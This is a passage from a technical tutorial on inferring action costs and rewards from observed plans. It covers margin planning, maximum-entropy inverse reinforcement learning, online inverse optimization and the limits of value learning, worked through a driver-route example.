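Here m is the number of examples, ζᵢ is the slack of example i, and κ sets the penalty on slack relative to the penalty on large weights. The factor bᵢ adjusts for the length of example i, and q is 1 or 2, depending on whether the method penalises slack or its square. Ratliff and colleagues write rewards instead of costs, which only reverses the signs.

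The margin L(π′, πᵢ) measures how much π′ differs from the example, for instance by the number of places it visits that the example avoids. Under the strict fit found earlier for the seven-road map, the driver's trip to F costs 3 and A→B→D→F costs 4. The second route visits B and D, which she avoided, so with the margin it must cost at least 2 more than her trip, or 5. Raising the cost of D→F from 2 to 3 satisfies this requirement.

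Like the floor, the margin discourages setting all the weights to zero. If they are all zero, every plan costs the same, so no alternative costs more than the observed plan by the required margin, and the slack is large. Ratliff and colleagues still have to keep costs positive for the planner, so they reset any weight with the wrong sign to zero or correct the costs directly.

To find the weights, the method repeatedly runs a planner on a map with temporarily lower costs in the places the teacher avoided. If the planner still returns the teacher's path, that path has the required margin. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weights to lower the cost of the teacher's path and raise the cost of the planner's path.

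In one experiment, the planner followed roads in another part of the map after training on a single example path along a road, and stayed hidden after training on a single path through trees. In another, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the planner often matched the desired path on new terrain. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next step. It predicted about 70% to 85% of steps correctly, but its paths were poor because a route needs many correct steps in a row. Hand-labelled costs looked plausible but gave worse paths than the learned costs. The experiments show that the approach can work, but they covered too few maps to establish how often it does.

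### Three routes on ten trips

All of these methods have trouble with an agent who varies her choices. Suppose another driver goes from A to F ten times. She takes A→C→E→F on seven trips, A→C→D→F on two and A→B→D→F on one.

A planner that always returns the same route can match at most seven of the ten trips. If counting and slack allow ties, they don't single out the most popular route. When all three routes cost the same, every trip is optimal and every gap is zero, so the seven-to-one preference has no effect on the answer.

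A margin does identify the favourite route. If each alternative has to cost 1 more than the observed route, and the observer ignores the penalty on large weights, the total slack is smallest when the second and third routes each cost exactly 1 more than the first. The seven trips on the first route then need no slack and the other three need 2 each, for a total of 6. But the costs would be the same if she had taken the second route once and the third twice.

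A probabilistic model can use the frequencies. It assumes that

P(π) = exp(−β c(π)) / Σ exp(−β c(π′)),

where the sum covers all plans for the task, including π. The number β controls how strongly the agent favours cheaper plans. If β is zero, she chooses every plan equally often, and as β grows she concentrates on the cheapest ones. Economists and physicists know this as a logit or Boltzmann distribution.

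Dividing the probabilities of two plans cancels the sum and gives

c(π₂) − c(π₁) = (1/β) ln(P(π₁)/P(π₂)).

With β = 1, the second route must cost ln(7/2) ≈ 1.25 more than the first, and the third must cost ln 7 ≈ 1.95 more than the first. The model then predicts exactly 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Treatment | Extra cost of second route | Extra cost of third route | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
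| Counting or slack, with ties | 0 | 0 | Any of the three |
| Slack with a margin of 1 | 1 | 1 | First route every time |
| Probability, β = 1 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 70%, 20% and 10% |

A model can match how often each route is taken without predicting every trip correctly. The observer will be right on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of days if he draws a route at random from the model each morning, and on 70% if he always names the lowest-cost route.

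We can also use the costs to make predictions about other tasks. One way to produce these differences is to set C→D to 2.25, A→B to 2.95 and every other road to 1. A trip from A to D then costs 3.25 through C and 3.95 through B, so the driver should go through C twice as often as through B.

### What β can and cannot tell

β and the costs appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling β and halving every cost leaves every probability the same. With β = 2, the extra costs in the example would be about 0.63 and 0.97. A driver who hardly minds the longer routes but chooses carefully can therefore take each route as often as one who minds them a lot but chooses carelessly.

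A known price can fix the scale. If the second route differs from the first only by a toll of €2.50, then 1.25 units of cost correspond to €2.50, and β is about 0.5 per euro. This works only if the driver weighs tolls as the model assumes. The frequencies alone don't show whether a departure from the lowest-cost plan reflects carelessness or a preference that the model omits.

Small samples also make the inferred costs less reliable. One trip in ten is weak evidence that the third route's true share is 10%. If she had never taken it, the best-fitting cost would be infinite. In practice, the observer has to penalise extreme costs or let similar roads share a cost.

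The probabilistic model is closely related to slack. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

−(1/β) ln P(π) = c(π) − c̃, where c̃ = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(−β c(π′)).

The quantity c̃ is a "soft minimum" of the plan costs. It is below the lowest plan cost when there are alternative plans, and approaches that cost as β grows. The action costs that make the observed plans most probable are therefore the ones that minimise the sum of the plans' gaps, measured from the soft minimum instead of the true minimum.

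This is why equal costs no longer give the lowest total. With three equal routes and β = 1, each trip has a soft gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the ten trips total about 10.99. With the fitted costs, the soft gaps for the three routes are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30, and the total is 8.02. Setting every cost to zero is no better than setting them all equal, so the probabilistic model doesn't need a floor to avoid that solution.

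### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at this model by a different argument. They describe each plan by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and consider all the probability distributions over plans whose average features equal those of the observed plans. Many distributions qualify. They choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that favours no plan more than the match requires. It has the form

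P(π) = exp(θᵀf(π)) / Z(θ),

where f(π) lists the plan's features, θ their weights in the reward, and Z(θ) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since a cost is a negative reward, this is the earlier formula with c(π) = −θᵀf(π) and β = 1.

The weights that satisfy the matching condition also make the observed plans most probable. To find them, the observer moves θ in the direction of the observed average features minus the model's current predicted average. If the agent's true costs depend only on these features, then plans drawn from the fitted model have the same average cost for her as her own plans, whatever her true weights are. The fitted model therefore does as well as the agent, but it also repeats her mistakes at the same rate.

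The observer doesn't have to list the plans to compute the probabilities. He sets Z to 1 at the destination and works backwards, using

Z(s) = Σ exp(−β c(a)) Z(γ(s, a)), summed over the actions available in s.

On the seven-road map with equal costs, two of the three routes to F leave A by the road to C, and the calculation correctly gives that road a probability of 2/3. An older model applies the same exponential formula separately at each junction, using the lowest remaining cost after each turn. At A, both roads lead to routes of equal cost, so the older model gives each road a probability of 1/2. The route through B has a probability of 1/2 and the two through C have 1/4 each, although all three cost the same.

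Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They used 22 features for road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on 7,403 others.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
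| Separate choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, and even the best model missed nearly half the trips by the stricter standard. All the drivers shared one set of weights, so some of the misses may reflect differences between drivers rather than randomness.

Where two-way streets allow loops, the sum over plans can be infinite. On a ten-by-ten grid with β = 1, it is infinite if each move costs 1 and finite if each costs 1.4. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. Restricting the sum to plans that never repeat a state would also keep it finite.

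In planning tasks, the model also counts reorderings as separate plans. Suppose a household can reach its goal either by cancelling three subscriptions in any order or by getting a pay rise, and both options cost the same. The model predicts cancellations six times out of seven. To fit a household that chooses each option half the time, it would have to infer that the three cancellations together cost ln 6 ≈ 1.79 more than the pay rise. Treating the six orders as one plan removes this distortion.

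### What has replaced the early methods

Margin planning needs only an ordinary planner at each step, so it takes little computation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports that margin planning has lost favour to probabilistic models because it performs poorly on noisy behaviour. The paper's method combines the two, using a probabilistic model for the first H steps and the lowest-cost path for the rest. It reduces to margin planning when H = 0 and to a maximum entropy model when H is unlimited.

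Much current work adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's reward and looks for the reward under which her behaviour is closest to optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, this is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. For rewards that are linear in known features, they also prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observed plans, so observing four times as many plans halves the typical error.

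The result holds even if the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, but the "error" is then the distance from the best weights within the model, which may not be the agent's own. This distance isn't affected by changes in the costs that leave behaviour unchanged. The aim is still to reproduce the agent, and with more data the observer gets closer to the best reproduction the model allows.

### Learning from a stream of decisions

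A navigation app doesn't have to wait for a complete record. It can recommend a route each morning, see which one the driver takes and adjust its costs. Researchers measure its success by regret, here the extra cost of its recommendations added up over the days. If c* is the driver's true cost function, π̂ₜ the recommendation on day t and πₜ her own route, then

regret after T days = Σ [c*(π̂ₜ) − c*(πₜ)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

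The app can have low regret without recovering c* or copying the driver, since a different route of equal cost adds no regret. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* defines separate regrets for how poorly the learned costs explain the agent's actions and how bad the learner's own proposals are.

The results below concern proposals, which the same paper, from 2026, measures by "decision regret".

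Sakaue and colleagues prove that if the driver always takes an optimal route, the regret grows no faster than d ln T, where d is the number of unknown costs. If her routes have a total suboptimality gap of Δ, the bound becomes

d ln T + √(Δ d ln T),

apart from constant factors. Suppose she wastes half a minute on every trip. Then Δ grows in proportion to T, but the bound grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero. The app doesn't need to know Δ in advance, because the method runs several copies of itself with different learning rates and combines their answers. But the comparison is with the routes she took, not with the best ones. If her routes had nothing to do with her costs, no method could learn those costs from them.

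When the driver makes no mistakes, the regret doesn't have to keep growing. In February 2026, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) still described a finite and practically useful bound for general choices as an open problem. By September, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) had a bound proportional to d. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then reduced it to less than 13√d for any number of days, if the lists that represent the costs and the routes are scaled to a length of at most 1. For seven roads, the total regret is below 35, while a single bad recommendation can add up to 2. No method can improve on √d by more than a constant factor, because an adversary can make each of the first d choices depend on a cost that the earlier choices didn't reveal.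 Colosseum, an automated research system built on Google's Gemini 4 model, found the proof, and the authors checked it in the proof language Lean.

These last two results allow for some mistakes. Let C be the total amount by which the driver's routes were worse, by her own costs, than the app's recommendations. The September method has regret of order d + C on the remaining days, but needs an upper limit on C in advance. Colosseum's proof also covers this case, with regret of order √d + C, and doesn't need that limit. These bounds suit a driver who makes a few bad mistakes. If she makes small ones every day, C can grow in proportion to T, and the bound of Sakaue and colleagues may be more informative, although it applies to a different measure of regret.

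### Pooling noisy records of one decision

Sometimes the agent's plan is optimal but the record of it is inaccurate. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* assumes that many noisy observations describe a single optimal decision, such as a patient's usual diet. It looks for one decision close to all the observations, whereas older methods look for a separate optimal decision near each one. With squared errors, the pooled method can use just the average of the observations.

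If the errors average out to zero, the expected distance between the estimated decision and the true one is at most 2σ/√K, where K is the number of observations and σ² is the expected squared size of one error. With 100 observations, the bound is σ/5. In a test with 50 variables, the method took 8 milliseconds on 10,000 observations, while the standard mixed-integer formulation reached its time limit on only 100.

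However, more records of the same decision don't narrow down the costs. They improve the estimate of the decision, but every cost function that makes it optimal remains possible, so the method returns the whole cone of these functions. The method is still meant to reproduce the agent's decision, or at least the decision underlying the noisy records.

Pooling would make sense for the driver with three routes if she always took the same route and a faulty GPS recorded others. If she drove all three, treating the less common ones as measurement errors would hide her actual behaviour.

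### Learning when nobody is optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several agents, none of whom needs to be optimal. For each one, the observer declares in advance the largest suboptimality gap that she could have. In terms of costs, agent k's plan πₖ gives the inequalities

c(πₖ) ≤ c(π′) + εₖ for every alternative π′.

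These inequalities look like the slack inequalities, but here the observer supplies εₖ instead of solving for it. The feasible costs are those that satisfy these inequalities for all the agents.

Suppose two drivers with the same costs make the two detours on the three-place map, and the observer is sure that neither detour was more than 1 too costly. Then

c(AC) + c(CB) ≤ c(AB) + 1,

c(AB) + c(BC) ≤ c(AC) + 1.

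Adding these inequalities gives c(CB) + c(BC) ≤ 2. If every road costs at least 1, both of these roads must cost exactly 1, and the inequalities then imply that A→B and A→C cost the same. A planner with these costs takes the direct road on both trips, which neither driver did. No costs would fit if the tolerance were below 1.

Kim and colleagues prove that new demonstrators can only shrink the set of feasible rewards, if the declared gaps are correct. They measure the remaining set by how suboptimal the truly best behaviour could be under any reward in it. One bound on this measure is small if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and has a small declared gap. Another bound applies even if no demonstrator is close to the best behaviour, but it requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that every badly wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's inequality.

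They also construct examples in which maximum entropy methods, and methods that learn from rankings of the demonstrators, remain wrong by a fixed amount however small the first bound is. A method that maximises probability tends to give frequent behaviour a high reward, even if that behaviour is a mistake. The examples prove only that this failure is possible, but the new method also did better in experiments in grid worlds and on fine-tuning language models.

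The declared gap is the weak point, because a gap that is too small can exclude the true costs and one that is too large excludes very little. The observer needs independent evidence for the size of the gap, such as a driver's experience or a test of her skill.

### Aiming to do better than the agent

In *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, Kitaoka (2026) looks for weights under which the optimal plan is at least as good as the observed one in every respect that matters, such as time and money. The method does not aim to reproduce the observed plan.

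Suppose a driver takes a route that lasts 30 minutes and has a €4 toll. She could have taken one with 25 minutes and €3, or one with 20 minutes and €9. Her route is a mistake whatever weights she puts on minutes and euros, since the second route is better on both. Let w be the weight on minutes and 1 − w the weight on euros. Compared with the second route, her suboptimality gap is

5w + (1 − w) = 1 + 4w.

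The gap is smallest when w is zero, so minimising it implies that she doesn't care about time. The only basis for this conclusion is that her mistake wasted more minutes than euros.

Kitaoka's loss instead compares the cheapest plan overall with the cheapest plan that is at least as good as hers in every respect:

loss = min c(π′) over the plans at least as good as π in every respect − min c(π′) over all plans.

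In the example, the second route is optimal for any w up to 6/11, so the loss is zero throughout that range. Her mistake no longer determines the estimate of how much she values time, and other trips can determine where in that range it falls.

A planner that minimises a weighted sum of time and money can't always match or outperform a driver on both. Say one route takes 20 minutes and costs €9, a second takes 30 minutes and costs €1, and a third takes 26 minutes and costs €6. The third is faster than the second and cheaper than the first, but no weights make it optimal. If the driver takes it, the planner will always choose a route that is either slower or more expensive.

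Kitaoka proves that if some weights succeed on every task, and the learned weights give a unique optimal plan that succeeds on each of the N observed tasks, then the learned weights' chance of failing on a new task is at most of order d/N, apart from logarithmic factors. In five experiments with three optimisation methods each, the new loss led to smaller shortfalls than the suboptimality loss in 14 of the 15 comparisons. A planner that uses these weights should depart from the driver's route whenever it finds a faster one with a lower toll, so a low match with her trips would not count against the planner.

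## How the problem relates to inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) also infers what an agent wants by assuming that she does the best she can. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so taking a road with a cost of 3 gives a driver a reward of −3.

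### How the two problems correspond

IRL usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Like a planning task, it has states and actions, but each action can lead to several states with different probabilities. Because the agent can't know in advance which states she will reach, she follows a *policy*, which specifies an action for every state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. A plan is a trajectory without chance events that ends when the goal is reached.

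| | Learning costs from plans | IRL in its usual form |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Minimises the sum of action costs | Maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less |
| What the observer sees | Plans, each with its start and goal | A policy, or trajectories that follow it |
| What an action does | Has one known outcome | Has several possible outcomes, sometimes with unknown probabilities |
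| When a task ends | At the goal | Often never |
| What carries the cost or reward | Actions | States, or pairs of a state and an action |

Behaviour is easier to interpret when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, a trajectory can go badly because of a poor choice or bad luck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that minimising the agent's suboptimality is equivalent to maximising the probability of her behaviour, but because of this ambiguity the equivalence does not hold for a finite record of random outcomes. Maximising the probability is then, in general, no longer a convex problem.

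Knowing the goal also helps. In most IRL, F is just another state with a reward, so the observer has to infer that the driver wants to be there. In a planning task he already knows this and infers only the costs of her actions along the way, so he can't learn that she would rather have gone to E.

### One goal or many

Morales and colleagues say that most IRL methods assume a single reward function, which they equate with a single goal, while each plan in their own problem can have its own goal. That fairly describes the standard problem, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats learning several reward functions as an extension of it. But a single reward function can cover many destinations, as when Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to taxi trips that ended all over Pittsburgh.

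*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), which Morales and colleagues don't cite, introduced a problem that is a closer match. A person carries out a series of tasks, maximising θ + R in each. The learner knows R, the reward specific to the task, but not θ, which is the same in every task. In the paper's driving example, R rewards a successful parking manoeuvre and θ includes courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. If R is instead a large reward for reaching a destination, and −θ is the cost of driving, this is almost the problem of the driver's trips. The main differences are that θ is assigned to states instead of actions and that outcomes may be uncertain.

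If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. In each task, the person starts in a random state s and can either stay there permanently or move to a reference state with a reward of zero. She stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive, so her choice shows whether θ(s) is above or below −R(s). The learner then sets R(s) to test the middle of the remaining range. If θ(s) is between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine it to within about 0.001. The same ten tasks work for every state at once, because each demonstration shows what she would do from every state.

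If someone else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify θ. It proposes a policy for each task, and if the proposal is worse than the person's own policy by more than ε, it counts as a mistake and she demonstrates hers. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it learns nothing more about θ.

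### Ng and Russell's condition

An observer could find the rewards that make a policy optimal by comparing it with every other policy, but with n states and k actions there are kⁿ policies. Ng and Russell's condition needs only n(k − 1) inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) state it in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as follows.

Let R be the column of rewards, one per state, and relabel the actions so that the observed policy always chooses action 1. Row i of the matrix Pₐ lists the probabilities of the next state after action a in state i. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. The long-run value of each state under the policy is then

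V = R + δP₁V, which gives V = (I − δP₁)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal exactly when action 1 leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. The reward of the current state drops out because the agent receives it whatever she does. So the condition is

(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − δP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a.

Like the comparisons between plans, these inequalities are linear in the unknowns. If an agent moves from place A to place B and stays there, although she could have stayed at A or gone back, the condition reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use this kind of move in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* to illustrate the ambiguity of IRL, since the agent may like B or dislike A.

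Any constant reward, including zero, always satisfies the condition, because the agent collects the same amount at every step whatever she does, which makes every policy optimal. So the case Komanduru and Honorio describe, in which only a zero reward fits, can't happen when δ is below 1.

In planning, adding a constant to every action's cost can change which plan is optimal, because plans differ in length. If A→B costs 2 on the three-place map and the other roads cost 1, the detour to B ties with the direct road. Adding 1 to every cost raises the detour to 4 and the direct road to 3. This is also why some sets of plans have no positive costs that fit them, while every policy has some reward that fits it.

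To avoid uninformative rewards, Ng and Russell look for the reward that best separates the observed policy from the others. For each state, their linear program computes the advantage of the observed action over the next best one. It maximises the sum of these advantages minus a penalty on large rewards, and caps the size of each reward. Komanduru and Honorio instead require every advantage to be at least 1 and look for the smallest rewards that achieve this.

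They also calculate how many samples an observer needs if he has to estimate the transition probabilities. The number grows in proportion to n² log(nk)/β², where β measures how clearly the best reward separates the observed actions from the alternatives. If the policy can only tie with an alternative, β is zero and no finite sample is enough, because the slightest estimation error can make the alternative look better. An observer of plans who knows exactly what each action does doesn't have this problem.

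### The feasible reward set

More recent work often describes all the rewards that fit instead of choosing one. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write this set in terms of costs. Apart from a scaling factor, a cost function c belongs to it if each state s can have a number u(s) such that

c(s, a) + δ E[u(s′)] ≥ u(s) for every state s and action a,

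with equality wherever the agent uses the action. Here s′ is the next state, E denotes an average over the possible outcomes, and u(s) is the lowest expected cost of continuing from s.

Without uncertainty or discounting, the numbers u are the road map's distance labels, measured to the destination instead of from the start. In the strict fit where C→D and D→F cost 2 and the other roads cost 1, the labels u for trips to F are 3 at A and B, 2 at C and D, 1 at E and 0 at F. Each road on A→C→E→F satisfies the condition with equality. Taking A→B instead gives a total of 1 + 3 = 4, which is 1 more than u(A). Trips to D need their own labels but must use the same c.

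Kim and colleagues define the set for rewards that are at least zero and add up to 1, which fixes the scale. Every such set still contains the constant reward, and they warn that a solver may return it. Junca and Leiva note that learning the whole set takes too much data when there are many states, and *Offline Inverse RL* calls it unrealistic with a fixed dataset unless the data cover the full space. An observer who has the road map knows where every road leads without seeing trips on all of them.

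### Potential shaping

Moving the cost of the wait at C from the road into the junction to the roads out of it, as in the earlier example, is a case of *potential shaping*, which the course notes *Inverse RL* attribute to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Give each state s any number φ(s), and add

δφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Without discounting, this changes the totals of all plans between the same two states by the same amount, just as the corresponding change to the road costs did.

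The seven-road map has six places, and adding the same number to every φ does nothing, so shaping can change the seven costs in five independent ways. The driver's choices can therefore depend on only two combinations of costs:

c(AB) + c(BD) − c(AC) − c(CD),

c(CE) + c(EF) − c(CD) − c(DF).

Even if the observer saw her make every possible trip on this map, he could learn nothing else except that the costs must be positive.

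In planning tasks where each action has a fixed cost, φ is much more constrained, because a given action must change it by the same amount wherever the agent performs it. A robot arm with ten blocks has 200 actions, because it can pick each block up from the table or put it down there, and stack each block on any other or lift it off. Unrestricted shaping could give each of the millions of possible arrangements a different φ. Fixed action costs leave only 100 free numbers, because each action that picks up a block reverses one that releases it, and whatever shaping adds to the cost of one it must subtract from the cost of the other.

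If the start and final arrangements are both fixed, they determine how many more times the arm stacks A on B than it lifts A off B. Raising the cost of stacking and lowering the cost of lifting by the same amount therefore changes the cost of every plan equally. So the observer can learn the combined cost of stacking and lifting, but not the cost of each. A goal that fixes only part of the final arrangement can reveal more, because some plans may then end with A on B and others without.

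Fixing the cost of each action thus rules out nearly all shaping, but it assumes that the agent's costs don't depend on the state. Observed plans can refute this assumption if no fixed costs fit them, but they can't confirm it, because for any fixed costs that fit, there are state-dependent costs that produce the same plans. An observer who assumes that lifting a block is equally costly in every state therefore can't present this as something he inferred from the plans.

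IRL needs similar assumptions. For agents who choose partly at random, Shehab and colleagues use a formula that gives every reward consistent with a policy π. Without its time indices, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − δ E[ν(s′)],

where ν can be any function of the state. So even if the observer knows the exact probability of each action, one number per state remains free. Shehab and colleagues let rewards vary over time, and choose those that change least often or depend on the fewest features.

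Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for the same partly random agents, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The discount factor is part of the shaping term, so a change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour under one discount factor generally does under another.

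An undiscounted planner has no discount factor to vary. New starts and destinations don't count as different environments, because shaping adds the same amount to every route between a given start and destination. Road closures don't help either, since this still holds for the routes that remain open. The observer would need the same action to lead somewhere else, as when roadworks divert A→C to E. Even then, he would have to assume that the driver minds the diverted road exactly as much as the old one.

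### What behaviour can say about values

This ambiguity doesn't matter if the aim is only to do as well as the agent in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Value learning has a more ambitious aim, which is for a machine to learn what people want so that it can act on their wishes even where they would have made a mistake.

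The machine then has to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

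The driver's two trips, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Minimises total cost | To avoid the costs that the observer inferred |
| Takes her usual routes whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Takes the step with the highest immediate reward | Exactly the steps she takes |
| Takes the step with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly the steps she takes |
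| Minimises total reward | More of everything that the first description says she avoids |

Watching a person for longer doesn't help to identify her reward function, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her policy perfectly. This could have serious consequences, because whatever a machine does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

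Preferring simpler descriptions gives an observer little reason to reject the last four. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any correct pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The middle three descriptions are among the simplest because they need little more than the policy and a few lines of code. The last description is longer than the first by only two minus signs.

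The proof depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the true description is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true description of a human is far from the simplest, since it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if this conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

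### Mistakes with unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without relying on strange planners. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it far from solved.

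Suppose a driver who has decided to give up smoking passes a tobacconist on her way home every evening and buys a packet of cigarettes. An observer can predict this perfectly by inferring either that she wants cigarettes or that she wants to stop but gives in whenever she sees the shop. A machine choosing her route would direct her past the shop if it acted on the first inference and around it if it acted on the second.

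Better predictions can't show which explanation is right, because both already predict everything she does. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour it should not copy. He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. The usual assumption that errors are random isn't enough, because people don't behave like rational agents with some noise added.

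He makes an exception for narrow domains where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one point to another, which he contrasts with designing a city or running a company.

### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of solving the problem. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgements, so people must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that no observation could establish. A machine could use these assumptions too. But such judgements also vary between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

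An observer who knows how people tend to err can build those errors into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents who plan, act for a while and then plan again. Its method can infer a goal even from actions that fail to achieve it. Building in errors works to the extent that the model of the agent's limits is right, and calling something a limit rather than a preference is already a normative assumption.

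In a cooperative setting, the person knows that a machine is trying to learn what she wants and helps it. Repeated IRL is partly cooperative, because the person evaluates each proposal and corrects the bad ones. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal proposal arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't notice that it is suboptimal. This rule is convenient for a driver choosing between familiar routes, but it treats her approval as correct by definition. Help can also mislead an observer who expects optimal plans, since a driver might take a slow route just to show the machine that the route exists.

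The simplest other evidence is what people say. The driver in Christiano's problem could tell the observer that she wants to stop smoking, but speaking is behaviour too, so his imaginary table already contains her answers. Her answers help only if the observer assumes that what she says is a better guide to her wishes than what she buys. Most people would probably accept this assumption for cigarettes, though they might be less sure about someone who says he enjoys the opera but never goes.

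### When the plans really are optimal

If the observer knows that the agent minimises total cost, he knows her planner and can rule out the drivers who ignore rewards or seek the lowest ones. Christiano's difficulty also disappears, because the agent makes no mistakes for the observer to remove or for a model of bias to correct.

One of the strange descriptions, that the driver wants exactly the steps she takes, is still consistent with optimal behaviour, because taking those steps maximises her total reward. Under this description, each step of every observed trip has a low cost and every other action has a high cost. The observer can reject it only by requiring one set of action costs to explain all the trips, whatever their destinations.

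Cooperation and stated preferences remain useful because optimal plans only narrow the possible costs to a cone. The driver could say whether she dislikes the road into C or the roads out of it, which we can't infer from her routes.

The observer still needs a reason to believe that the plans are optimal. If the agent is software, he may be able to read its code and prove that it always finds a lowest-cost plan. He can't prove this about a person from her plans, because finding costs that fit them doesn't show that she was minimising those costs. Optimality is a weak assumption for a commuter who has driven the same roads for years, but a much stronger one for a household that cancels three memberships when it could have asked for a pay rise, since the household may never have considered asking.

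## Checking that the learned costs return the observed plans

An observer can check a learned cost function by giving it to a planner, solving the observed tasks again and comparing the new plans with the observed ones. This *replanning test* doesn't require the agent's true costs, so it works as well for a driver's preferences as for her travel times.

Costs that a program chose to make the plans optimal can still fail the test. The program may have compared the plans with only some of their alternatives, and if the plans contradict each other, no costs can make them all optimal. The observer can also run the test with simpler costs, such as 1 for every action, to see whether the learned costs reproduce the plans any better.

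### What counts as a match

Let ĉ be the learned cost function, π an observed plan, and m the lowest cost of any plan for the same task under ĉ. The least demanding check is whether the observed plan is optimal:

ĉ(π) = m.

This is a *cost match*. It fails if the planner finds a plan that costs less than the observed one.

A cost match allows any number of other plans to tie with the observed one. To exclude ties with plans the agent never used, the observer can require a strict fit:

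ĉ(π) < ĉ(π′) for every unobserved alternative π′.

If he has seen the agent use j different plans for a task, he can ask a top-k planner for the j + 1 lowest-cost plans. At least one of these is unobserved, and π fails if any unobserved plan on the list costs no more than π. Unobserved reorderings always cause π to fail this check, so he may prefer a planner that returns only one plan for each set of actions.

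He can also look at the plan π̂ that the planner actually returns and check for a *plan match*:

π̂ = π.

For someone using a navigation app, this is the most important check. If the observer has seen only one plan for the task, a strict fit guarantees a plan match. Without a strict fit, a match can be luck. For example, a planner that tries roads in alphabetical order may happen to break a tie the way the driver did. The observer can shuffle the order of the actions and run the planner again to see whether the plans still match. If he has seen several plans for one task, at most one of them can match in any run.

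For a plan that fails the cost match, the suboptimality gap

ĉ(π) − m

measures how far it is from optimal. The table applies these checks to the driver's two trips under four cost functions from earlier examples.

| Costs | Trip to D: observed route and cheapest alternative | Trip to F: observed route and cheapest alternative | Result |
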